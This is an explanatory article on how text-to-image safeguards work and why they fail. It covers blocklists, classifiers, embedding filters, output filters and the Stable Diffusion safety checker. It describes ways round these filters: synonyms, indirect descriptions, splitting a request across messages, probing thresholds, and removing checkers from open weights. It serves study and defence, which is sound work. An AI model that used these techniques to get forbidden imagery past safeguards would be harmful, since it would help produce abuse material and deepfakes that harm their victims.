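# Why prompt filters and text-embedding suppression fail against adversarial prompts in text-to-image models

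## How a prompt becomes a picture and where safeguards are placed

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt, such as "a man holding a red umbrella". Much of the research on the subject uses Stable Diffusion because its developers let anyone download its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI and Google offer their image models only as online services. Developers of both kinds of model try to prevent certain pictures with safeguards that check the prompt, check the finished picture, or change the model or the data that passes through it. Many of these safeguards fail against prompts that look harmless, mostly because of how the model turns words into a picture.

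### The pictures at issue

Developers' rules differ, but they usually forbid sexual pictures of real people who did not consent, child sexual abuse material, gore, and pictures meant to deceive voters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) names deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion among the misuses of these models. "Nudifying" tools once only removed the clothing from a still photograph, but according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they can now make sexual videos of anyone who has a picture online. The IWF, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, helps run a helpline for under-18s. In the first half of 2026, the helpline received 420 reports of sexual or nude imagery that the child believed somebody had faked, compared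 with 397 in all of 2025 (IWF, *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 2026).

IWF analysts also count AI-generated abuse material. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 realistic images for 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images that the analysts recorded. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, which brings the 2025 total to 8,029 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That total was 14% above the previous year's, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If the IWF counted both years the same way, it found about 7,000 still images in 2024, so stills fell in 2025. But the IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found more images in six months than in all of 2025, and bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*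 (2026) gives 6,310 for the half-year. These counts cover only what analysts found, and don't show how many pictures got past an online service's filter and how many came from a model that somebody had altered on a private machine.

### From words to a text embedding

An early version of Stable Diffusion first splits the umbrella prompt into six tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input always has 77 positions. A start marker takes the first, the prompt's tokens take the next six, and end-of-text (EOT) markers fill the remaining 70.

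A network called the text encoder then turns each of the 77 positions into a vector of 768 numbers. Together, these 59,136 numbers form the text embedding, the only form in which the image model receives the prompt. The encoder computes each vector from the token at that position and the tokens before it, so "umbrella" gets a different vector in "a red umbrella" than in "a broken umbrella". The prompt's meaning therefore spreads across positions. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) found that even the EOT embeddings in the padding carry much of that meaning.

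Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for pictures. CLIP's developers trained the pair on pictures with their captions, so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched ones do not. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

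For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, so the vectors are unrelated. CLIP's vectors have more components, but the calculation is the same. A safeguard can use it to measure how close a prompt or picture is to a forbidden concept.

To measure similarity, CLIP condenses the whole caption into a single vector, but the image model uses all 77 token vectors. A filter based on CLIP similarity therefore checks only a summary of the model's input, and a detail that barely changes that summary can still shape the picture.

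### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, and not on pixels. One network compresses pictures into latents and a partner network, the decoder, expands them again. During training, the software adds random noise n to the latent of a training picture, and a third network, the denoiser, has to predict that noise. It receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number t and the text embedding c of the caption. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the average squared error small:

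$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\|n-\Phi_\theta(z_t,c)\|^2$$

To make a new picture, the software starts with a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and the software removes part of that noise. This repeats, usually for tens of steps, until a clean latent remains.

The text embedding enters at every step through the cross-attention layers. Each location in the latent produces a query vector, and each of the 77 text vectors produces a key and a value. The layer compares the location's query with all 77 keys, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and gives the location the weighted average of the values. Where the umbrella is forming, much of the weight goes to the token "umbrella". Plotting one token's weights across the picture produces an attention map, which shows where that token had its influence.

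One more operation matters for safeguards. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt's embedding c and one with the embedding ∅ of an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. Kim and Qi write this step, known as classifier-free guidance, as

$$\tilde\Phi_\theta(z_t,c)=\Phi_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big(\Phi_\theta(z_t,c)-\Phi_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big),\qquad \alpha>1$$

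Suppose that for one number in the latent, the empty prompt gives 0.2 and the real prompt gives 0.3. With α = 7.5, the software uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. Guidance multiplies the difference the prompt makes, so pictures follow their prompts closely, but it can also amplify a weak trace of a concept in the text embedding several times.

Finally the decoder D turns the clean latent into pixels. With y for the prompt, z_T for the initial noise and E for the text encoder, the entire process fits on one line:

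$$\text{picture}=D\big(\tilde\Phi_\theta(z_T,\,E(y))\big)$$

Here Φ̃ stands for the full run of denoising steps. The picture depends on the starting noise and the model's weights as well as the prompt. The noise differs from run to run, so one prompt yields many pictures, and the weights determine whatever the prompt leaves open. In a harmless example from Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion often adds glasses when asked for "a man", partly because many of its training pictures show men in glasses under captions that never mention them. Asked for "a man without glasses", it usually draws them anyway. Over 1,000 pictures, the detection score for glasses was 0.819 with that prompt and 0.122 with "a face without glasses". The wording of the two prompts gives little basis for predicting which one would produce glasses.

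Image systems inside chat products, such as ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, add a large language model at the front that reads the conversation and any uploaded picture. In some designs, it then writes a fuller prompt for a separate image model. In others, the same network produces a representation of the picture itself. The request may depend on earlier messages or the upload, so the last message alone may not show what the user wants. There may also be no separate 77-position embedding to edit. Findings about Stable Diffusion's text embedding therefore need not apply to these systems, though they still have an input, weights, and an output picture.

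### Four places for a safeguard

The one-line formula shows that a developer can intervene at the prompt y, the text embedding E(y), the weights, or the finished picture.

A prompt filter decides from the input whether a request may proceed. Its simplest form is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that trigger a refusal. The filter uses little compute because it can refuse a request before the computationally intensive denoising begins, and on a hosted service it can also use the account's history. But it has to predict what the model will draw without seeing the image, and the glasses example shows that a prompt's wording may only loosely determine the result. The filter–generator gap is the difference between what a filter recognises in a prompt and what the image model draws from it.

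A safeguard can also act one stage later, on the text embedding that the denoiser receives. At this stage it no longer depends on exact spelling, and two phrasings of the same idea may have similar embeddings. Embedding suppression removes a concept from the embedding at generation time without changing the model's weights. It cannot remove content that the model adds without being prompted, because the embedding contains no trace of that content.

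Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. The change applies the same way to every request, whether it comes from a doctor or a harasser, and leaves no record of attempts to generate the concept. Unlike a separate filter, the change is copied along with the weights. The survey by Kim and Qi uses "concept erasure" more broadly, to include methods that intervene only while the model runs.

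The output filter checks the finished picture before the user gets it. It has the best evidence about content because most rules concern the picture, which it can inspect directly even if the prompt looked innocent. But the pixels do not show some facts the rules depend on, such as whether a person in the picture exists or agreed to it, or whether a picture of a politician giving a speech is satire or an attempt to pass off a fake event as real. By this stage, the developer has also paid to generate the picture. Watermarks and other ways of tracing a picture to its source are used after it has left the system, and help more with investigation than prevention.

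### Who writes the prompts

An adversarial prompt is one that somebody has chosen so that a safeguard lets it pass while the model still draws the forbidden content. A prompt that passes a filter but produces a harmless picture doesn't qualify, and neither does a crude request that a weak filter happens to miss, because nobody designed it to evade the filter. Forbidden pictures can also appear without an adversary, since a model can add details that nobody asked for, such as glasses or nudity.

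Most people who use an image service never write an adversarial prompt. They describe what they want in plain words, may break a rule by accident, and give up or rephrase innocently after a refusal. Even a simple filter stops many of this group's prohibited requests, and its main failing for them is likely to be over-refusal, which means blocking requests that the rules allow.

A persistent user of a hosted service has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs, but they can try again after each refusal and learn from the results. The developer can log these attempts, limit their number, close the account, and quickly replace a filter without disclosing how the new one works.

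Those advantages disappear once someone has the model's weights (white-box access). Prompt filters and output filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so that person can leave them out. Only safeguards built into the weights remain, and further training may be able to undo them. Whether a safeguard works therefore depends on which user it is supposed to stop.

### Counting successes and mistakes

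Studies of safeguards often use three measures. Recall is the share of forbidden cases that a safeguard catches. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that it blocks. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that yield forbidden content. The counts below are invented examples for an image model's prompt filter.

| Requests | Sent | Refused | Let through | Forbidden pictures |
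|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forbidden, in plain words | 100 | 90 | 10 | 8 |
| Allowed | 900 | 45 | 855 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 200 | 140 | 60 | 30 |

The filter's recall is 90 / 100 = 90% on the plainly worded requests but only 140 / 200 = 70% on the adversarial prompts, so a recall figure means little without a description of the test prompts. Over-refusal is 45 / 900 = 5%, and the attack success rate is 30 / 200 = 15%.

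When forbidden requests are rare, even a 5% over-refusal rate can make most of a filter's refusals mistakes. In the first two rows, one request in ten is forbidden. If it were one in a thousand, a million requests would contain 1,000 forbidden ones, of which the filter would refuse 900. It would also refuse 49,950 of the 999,000 allowed ones. About 98% of its refusals would then be mistakes, even though its recall and over-refusal rate had not changed. This limits how strict developers of popular services can make a filter.

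Attack success rates are harder to compare because studies count attempts differently. In the table, 30 of the 200 adversarial prompts gave a forbidden picture, a rate of 15%. A study that counted only the 60 prompts that the filter let through would report 50%. If the 200 attempts were ten tries at each of 20 different pictures, and 12 of those pictures appeared at least once, a study that counted pictures would report 60%. This rate over repeated tries is the one that matters for the persistent user. It would be about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰) if every try had an independent 15% chance, but the invented figure is lower because successes cluster on the easier targets.

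Researchers at the company White Circle got explicit pictures past the filters of hosted OpenAI and Google systems in about 13% of attempts, according to watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. A user who can keep trying may have a much higher chance of getting at least one picture through.

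## Screening the prompt: word lists, classifiers and language-model checks

Developers build prompt filters in four main ways. A blocklist checks for forbidden words, and a text classifier scores the wording as a whole. A third kind of filter scores the vectors that the image model's text encoder has already produced. The fourth kind, which needs the most computation, uses a language model to check the request against written rules. The examples below assume a service whose rules ban pictures of umbrellas.

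### Blocklists

A service with "umbrella" on its blocklist refuses "a man holding a red umbrella" but accepts "a man holding a red parasol". The developer also has to decide what counts as a match. If the software searches for the letters anywhere in the prompt, one entry covers "umbrellas" too, but an entry for "hat" would block every prompt that contains "that" or "what". Whole-word matching avoids this but misses plurals and misspellings unless the developer lists them.

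Word lists take almost no compute to run, a developer can add a name within minutes, and every refusal has an obvious cause. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, lists Midjourney among the services that use them.

The same team measured how much a blocklist depends on exact wording. They used a language model to write prompts about 723 harmful concepts, and a harmless version of each prompt that kept the scene but dropped the concept. They also made versions of the harmful prompts that replaced the concept's name with a synonym or with adversarial text. On 578 of the concepts, a blocklist of the concepts' names classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones used those names, 54.9% when they used synonyms and 58.7% when they used adversarial text.

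Half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would have scored 50%. If r is the recall and f the over-refusal rate, accuracy on such an even mix is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{r+(1-f)}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r-f=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 54.9% therefore means the list refused harmful prompts only about 10 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 61 points when the harmful prompts used the listed names. On the other 145 concepts, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 48.2% with synonyms, which means the list refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

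A developer who tests only with plain wording will not notice this weakness. They won't find it in the service's log either, because a prompt that the list misses looks like any other accepted request.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier gives each prompt y a score p(y) between 0 and 1 and refuses the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. Since "parasol" and "umbrella" appear in similar sentences, a classifier can learn to treat them alike without a list of synonyms. Lowering τ raises both recall and over-refusal. Most of the work comes before deployment, because the developer needs labelled examples of everything the rules forbid. Each new rule requires new examples and retraining.

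In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a classifier of this kind with a blocklist and two output filters. Their benchmark contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from explicit sexual pictures to company logos and political figures. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite the collected prompts for clarity, and kept only those that produced the intended content in trials with two image models. They then added each filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated two pictures per prompt, and counted the filter as having failed on a prompt if an automatic detector found the forbidden content in either picture. The table gives the share of prompts on which each filter failed, overall and in four of the categories.

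| Filter | All prompts | Explicit sexual | Weapons and conflict | Logos | Cartoon characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% | 82.6% |
| Blocklist | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Output filter for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| Output filter for other offensive content | 51.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 72.0% | 79.0% |
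| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The blocklist was the best single filter, and adding the other three improved on it only a little. The classifier did better than the blocklist on weapons and explicit sexual content but missed most logos and cartoon characters, which it was not designed to detect.

This doesn't make a word list the best filter. Zhang and colleagues wrote the list for the benchmark's own categories after finding existing lists too narrow. Their rewriting also made the prompts state the forbidden content clearly, which favors a word list. The comparison included no harmless prompts, so a filter that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Adversarial prompts that avoided every listed term often got past the blocklist but did poorly against the classifier. Indirect descriptions did much better against the classifier.

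In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the same publicly available classifier on two sets of harmless, ordinary picture captions. It refused 29% of one set and 35% of the other, so some of its success on risky prompts may come from refusing many prompts of every kind.

### Filters that read the text embedding

The text encoder already processes every prompt, so a filter can reuse its output. The simplest version compares CLIP's summary vector for the prompt with its vector for "umbrella" and refuses the prompt if the two are too similar. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a CLIP similarity filter correctly classified 62.8% of plainly worded prompts and 50.4% of adversarial ones, the latter no better than guessing. This may be partly because naming a single object barely changes the summary vector.

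Their own filter, Latent Guard, gives more weight to the words that matter. For each concept k on a list K, a small attention layer compares the concept's vectors with the prompt's token vectors, favours the related tokens and condenses the result into one vector h(y,k). A separate vector h(k) represents the concept alone. The filter then applies a similarity threshold:

$$\text{refuse } y\quad\text{if}\quad \max_{k\in K}\ \cos\big(h(k),\,h(y,k)\big)>\tau$$

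In an invented example, the list contains only "umbrella" and τ is 0.8. The prompt "a woman under a parasol" has a similarity of 0.86 to "umbrella", and "a tent in a meadow" has 0.64, so the filter refuses the first prompt and passes the second. With τ at 0.6, it would refuse both.

The layer is trained to place a prompt close to the concept it contains and far from other concepts. For the umbrella ban, the training set would pair "a man holding an umbrella" with a near-copy such as "a man holding a newspaper". Without these harmless near-copies in training, the chance that a random harmful prompt phrased with a synonym scored above a random harmless one fell from 91% to 61%.

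With the full training, Latent Guard classified 86.8% of plainly worded prompts correctly, 82.8% of those with synonyms and 82.9% of adversarial ones. It did almost as well on concepts absent from its training. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond. A developer can add a concept without retraining, but accuracy still depends on which concepts the list covers. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the concepts, accuracy on prompts from an outside dataset fell from 79.4% to 60.0%. They also tuned the threshold separately for each outside dataset, so a service that has to fix its threshold in advance may do worse.

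A persistent user can also learn to get around a fixed threshold. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disciplined Diffusion* that small changes can bring a prompt's similarity just below τ without removing its forbidden meaning, and that users can learn from each refusal which side of the threshold a prompt is on. Their system compares a prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless examples, then edits the offending part of the picture and returns the rest, so the user gets no clear refusal to learn from. This hides the boundary only as long as the user can't tell an edited picture from an unedited one.

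GuardT2I, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, translates a prompt's text embedding back into ordinary language. A disguised prompt may look like nonsense or a harmless scene, but if its embedding is close to that of "umbrella", the translation should contain that word, and a blocklist can catch it. The filter also compares the translation with the original prompt and refuses the request if the two differ too much. The developer gets a readable reason for each refusal, but has to run a language model on every request.

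SafeGuider checks a single vector, the EOT embedding directly after the prompt, which summarises the tokens before it. A three-layer network turns the vector's 768 numbers into a safety score, and the prompt passes if the score exceeds 0.5. Qi and colleagues trained the network on about four-fifths of a collection of 19,860 prompts, which contained 9,275 harmless captions and was otherwise adversarial. The filter needs no list of concepts, but it depends on the text encoder. The team had to retrain the network for one of the two encoders in Flux.1, a newer image model.

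The next table shows part of their comparison. The first two columns give the share of sexual prompts that each filter let through from I2P, a collection of prompts that people had shared online, and P4D, a collection of machine-made adversarial prompts. The last column gives the share of ordinary captions that each filter refused.

| Filter | I2P let through | P4D let through | Captions refused |
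|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 35.3% | 0.15% |
| The text classifier discussed above | 25.0% | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

OpenAI Moderation and Azure Content Moderator are general text-moderation services, so their results here do not measure the checks that OpenAI now runs on image requests. Both rarely refused a harmless caption, but they let most of the I2P prompts through. GuardT2I and the text classifier refused too many harmless captions. GuardT2I refused almost half of them, which would rule it out for a service with mostly innocent users, at least with the settings in this test.

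SafeGuider looks much better than the rival filters on both counts, but its developers ran all the tests, including those of the rivals. Their harmless prompts were captions of ordinary pictures, while many of the forbidden ones were written in the style of prompts that hobbyists share online. A network could score well partly by recognising that style, and an artist who uses it might have harmless prompts refused far more often than 0.15% of the time.

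The comparison also counted every forbidden prompt that passed a text filter as a failure, without checking the image it produced. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from the I2P collection for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, and only 32% contained risky content. The share may be higher for the sexual prompts alone, but a filter that refuses nearly all of them probably refuses some that would have produced a harmless picture.

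The best evidence for SafeGuider comes from a test in which Qi and colleagues optimised adversarial prompts against the filter itself. At most 1.84% of these prompts both passed the filter and produced a forbidden picture. When the optimisation put more emphasis on passing the filter, more prompts passed, but fewer of those produced forbidden content. This suggests that using the image model's own encoder helps, because a prompt that loses its forbidden meaning for the filter tends to lose it for the image model too. However, the team adapted existing attacks for this test, and a determined outsider may find a better one.

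SafeGuider can also return a picture instead of refusing. It searches for tokens to drop until the shortened prompt has a safety score of at least 0.8 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. In the team's timing test, the filter added about 12 seconds to a 65-second generation. On the sexual I2P prompts, this removed 83% of the nudity that a detector had found. Refusal would have stopped almost 95% of the same prompts, so returning a picture probably gives less protection.

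### Language-model checks

A language model can check a prompt against a policy written in ordinary sentences, which the developer can change by editing the text. The model returns a verdict, sometimes with a category or a reason. In a chat product, the check can also cover earlier messages and uploaded pictures. Liu and colleagues list a language model among the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, alongside blocklists and image classification.

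In their own tests, a language model with 7 billion parameters classified 74.7% of plainly worded prompts correctly, less than the blocklist's 80.5%. On adversarial prompts it classified 86.7% correctly, the best result of any filter. It had only a general instruction to recognise unsafe prompts, without the list of concepts, so it may have judged harm differently from the people who built the test. The model is also small and old by the standards of 2026, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current checks.

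It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard. That is short compared with the time needed to generate a picture, but the service pays for the check on every request, including harmless ones. A developer can save money by sending only doubtful prompts to the language model, but a cheaper filter then determines which prompts count as doubtful.

Some language models are built for moderation. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 4, on 2,648 prompts whose harm a reader could recognise without local knowledge. The model blocked only 50.5% of them. Its categories cover conversations, and a description that is harmless in conversation can still produce a forbidden picture.

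### The filter–generator gap

All of these filters judge text, which the image model may interpret differently. A language model learns mainly from documents and conversations, whereas CLIP's text encoder learned from captions. Suppose a filter must block images of umbrellas and the prompt is "a man without an umbrella". A competent language model will interpret this as a request for no umbrella and let the prompt pass. But Stable Diffusion usually drew glasses when the prompt said "a man without glasses", so it might well add the umbrella. A crude blocklist would have refused the prompt, so in this case the filter that handles English better is worse at predicting what Stable Diffusion will draw.

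The gap can also lead to unnecessary refusals. Early versions of Stable Diffusion cut off the part of a prompt that doesn't fit into the 77 positions. If "umbrella" comes after the cut, a filter that reads the whole prompt will refuse the prompt because of a word the image model never receives.

The simplest way to get an umbrella past a filter is to describe it without naming it, which a user may do unintentionally. For example, the prompt "a dome of waterproof cloth on thin metal ribs, with a curved handle" matches no entry on the blocklist, and a classifier may have seen few such descriptions in training. A filter that uses the text embedding has a better chance of catching it, because a description that leads the image model to draw an umbrella must affect the embedding in some way.

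Sometimes a prompt conveys a forbidden concept only through a combination of phrases. If umbrellas are forbidden, "A commuter with dry hair in a downpour, one arm raised, gripping a wooden handle" contains no suspicious phrase, but an umbrella is the obvious way to complete the scene. A filter that looks for one concept at a time may find nothing. A language model can infer the missing object, but it may also refuse a prompt about a commuter holding a strap in a tram. In a chat, a user may spread the description over several messages.

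Other languages and cultural references cause similar problems. A list of English words won't contain the French "parapluie", and "Mary Poppins floating over London" implies an umbrella only to readers who know the character. Culture can also change what a picture means, even when everyone agrees on what it shows. In Chinese, the word for umbrella sounds like a word for separating, so an umbrella is an unlucky wedding present. Viewers in Shanghai could therefore see an insult in a picture of a guest handing one to the couple, where viewers in Manchester would see a practical gift. An output filter would also have difficulty judging what such a picture means.

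The image model can also add umbrellas that the prompt doesn't mention, as it adds glasses to "a man". "A busy London street on a rainy evening" will probably produce them, but a filter can't tell from the prompt whether a particular picture will include them, and refusing every rainy street would be absurd. In June 2026, an innocuous request to ChatGPT produced disturbing pictures. A prompt filter that passes such a request has judged the text correctly, so the model itself or a check on the finished picture must prevent the result.

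### Harm that depends on culture

Jang and colleagues built CuRSE-Bench to test how safeguards handle cultural meaning. They collected symbols, gestures and practices that have a harmful meaning in one of six world regions, with at least two sources for each. A language model then placed them in everyday scenes. For each of the 10,709 resulting prompts, at least one native speaker confirmed that it was harmful in the region concerned. The benchmark also has a control arm of 2,648 prompts, on which the team tested Llama Guard. All the prompts are in English, so the results don't show how filters perform in other languages.

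The team ran a subset through five openly available image systems. Each system had its own output filter, and all five shared one prompt filter. On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters.

| System | Culture-specific prompts that passed both filters | Control prompts that passed both filters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 96.7% | 90.7% |
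| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 96.7% | 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 96.1% | 89.3% |

The bypass rate for the control prompts averages about 88%, so these filters missed most harmful prompts of any kind, and only the difference of about eight points suggests a cultural blind spot. The prompt filter alone refused 7.9% of the controls and 1.1% of the culture-specific prompts. The 96.3% figure is the share of prompts that got past the filters, whether or not the picture clearly showed the intended symbol, so it is not an attack success rate.

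Llama Guard 4 showed the opposite pattern, blocking more of the culture-specific prompts (54.4%) than the controls (50.5%). It did worst on religious harm, blocking 37% of those prompts, compared with 58% for political harm. The benchmark has no control prompts for either subject, so the low figure for religion may come partly from a general weakness on the subject, and not only from unfamiliar symbols.

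Jang and colleagues tested cultural knowledge more directly by having a language model score, from 0 to 10, how strongly each scene fitted a named type of harm. The model gave the culture-specific prompts an average of 7.74 with a short description of the relevant region's history and norms, and 6.92 without one. On the controls, the two averages differed by only 0.02. When the researchers replaced the East Asian description with the European one, the model's average on East Asian prompts fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it reached with no description. The benefit therefore depended on the description matching the region.

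The advantage of regional knowledge also depended on the instructions. In a small pilot, it disappeared when the instructions told all judges to consider coded meanings and warned the regional judges against inflating scores. The team thinks the hint helped the judge without regional knowledge, while the warning lowered the regional judges' scores. If so, adding a sentence about coded meanings to a general filter's instructions may provide part of the benefit of a regional description.

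A developer could write such a description for each country where the service operates, but a picture made in one country can appear in another a minute later. Applying every region's rules everywhere would catch more of these cases but would also block scenes that are ordinary in most of the world.

### What theory says about the limits

Two theoretical papers on language models argue that filters have limits which better engineering can't remove. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that a filter cannot always determine whether a text breaks a rule about its meaning. They drew on a result from computability theory that no general procedure can work out from a program's text what it will do. They also considered models that follow instructions well enough to answer in a code that the filter cannot read. More simply, they argued that users can request harmless pieces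 separately and combine them into something forbidden.

Ball and colleagues proved a result about prompt filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, published in 2025. They assumed that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects, and that certain cryptographic puzzles have no shortcut. Under those assumptions, there are language models for which somebody can construct adversarial prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. In the notation used for the blocklist,

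$$r-f\approx 0$$

A filter that refused 90% of these adversarial prompts would also have to refuse about 90% of the harmless prompts they resemble. The proof shows that such language models can exist, but it doesn't estimate how often such prompts occur in practice.

Neither result transfers directly to Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder handles at most 77 positions, and the denoiser then runs for a set number of steps. The system doesn't run programs or solve puzzles that a user puts into the prompt. Because the calculation always ends, a filter with enough computing power could generate the picture from the same starting noise and inspect the result. Such a filter would be an output filter, with the same computing demands and errors. Whether a filter that uses much less computation can predict the picture well enough is a practical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.

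Chat products fit the theory's assumptions more closely because a language model processes the request first. If it writes a new prompt for a separate image model, the developer can filter that prompt as well as the user's message. The second check is more informative because anything the user hid in the original message has to appear in a form the image model can draw. When one network handles both text and images, there may be no intermediate prompt to check.

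The argument about separate pieces does apply to pictures. Someone could ask for a dome of red cloth in one picture and a man with a raised fist in another, then combine them in a photo editor. None of the prompts or generated pictures would break the umbrella ban, so an output filter wouldn't help.

### The use of an incomplete filter

The theoretical results concern the worst case, in which a user finds a prompt that gets past the filter. A filter that fails in that case can still block ordinary users' forbidden requests. On a hosted service, it can also make evasion harder if the developer acts on the refusals.

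Suppose that a service suspends an account after five refusals. Let q be the chance that an adversarial prompt produces a forbidden picture, and assume that the attempts are independent and that the filter refuses every unsuccessful one. The user's chance of getting at least one forbidden picture before the suspension is

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

This comes to about 56% for q = 15% and about 10% for q = 2%. These figures only illustrate how the filter and the account rule reinforce each other, because real attempts are not independent and a suspended user may open another account.

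The same rule can hurt innocent users. With an over-refusal rate of 5%, a user who sends 100 harmless prompts can expect five refusals, enough for a suspension. With a rate of 0.15%, the user can expect about one refusal in 670 prompts. A developer may therefore do better with a filter that misses somewhat more harmful prompts but rarely refuses harmless ones, because the service can then act more firmly when a prompt is refused.

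## Screening the finished picture

An output filter examines the picture itself, so the prompt's wording doesn't matter. If a service forbids pictures of umbrellas, the filter can look for an umbrella whether the prompt named it, described it indirectly or never mentioned it.

The filter can still miss the umbrella if the developer left umbrellas off its list of categories or set the threshold for refusal too high. The filter also converts the picture into numbers before classifying it, and those numbers may barely reflect a small umbrella in a crowd. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the two output filters had opposite blind spots. Adversarial prompts also succeeded more often against them than against the text filters, so an output filter isn't necessarily stronger than a text filter.

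### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022 included an output filter called the safety checker. Its code was public but undocumented, and the forbidden concepts appeared only as lists of numbers. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code what the checker did.

CLIP's image encoder converts the finished picture into a vector v of 768 numbers. The checker then computes the cosine similarity between v and each of 17 fixed vectors, which are CLIP's text vectors for forbidden concepts, each expressed as a word or short phrase. Each concept k has its own threshold τ_k, between 0.18 and 0.22. These thresholds are low because even a picture and a text that match well usually have a cosine similarity far below 1 in CLIP. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black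 image.

Three further vectors represent depictions of children. If the picture is close enough to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01:

$$\text{refuse if }\ \cos(v,c_k)>\tau_k-a\ \text{ for any }k,\qquad a=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if the picture matches one of the three}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose "umbrella" were one of the 17 concepts, with a threshold of 0.19. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if it also seemed to show a child. At 0.17 it would pass either way. The extra protection therefore affects only pictures that score just below the threshold.

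The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The team recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and got the other two from a list they learned of after publication. All 17 were sexual, so the checker passed violent or gory pictures at any threshold, including violent pictures of children. It also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people. App developers could easily have expected a "safety checker" to cover more than sexual content.

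The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When the team asked for a photograph of a well-known politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 results, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with another politician's, an actress's, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of this man close to the general label for unsafe content. The checker also blocked some abstract images.

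Rando and colleagues recommended that developers document what their filters look for, publish known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones. They also favoured releasing models in stages. Stability AI had first released a version for researchers, but it made the model public only 12 days later. The checker was added to the code just three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

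Documentation also helps people who want to evade a filter. For an open model this matters little, because they can switch the checker off. A hosted service takes a greater risk by publishing its exact thresholds, but it can still tell customers which categories it checks.

### One vector for a whole picture

Even with a complete list of concepts, the checker would have trouble with small objects, because one vector has to represent everything in the picture. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the problem. Let u be the direction of the banned object and b a direction perpendicular to it that represents everything else, both of length 1. If the object contributes a share w and the rest contributes 1 − w, the picture's vector and its similarity to the banned concept are

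$$v=w\,u+(1-w)\,b,\qquad \cos(v,u)=\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

With an assumed threshold of 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Object's share w | Similarity | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | Refuse |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | Pass |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | Pass |

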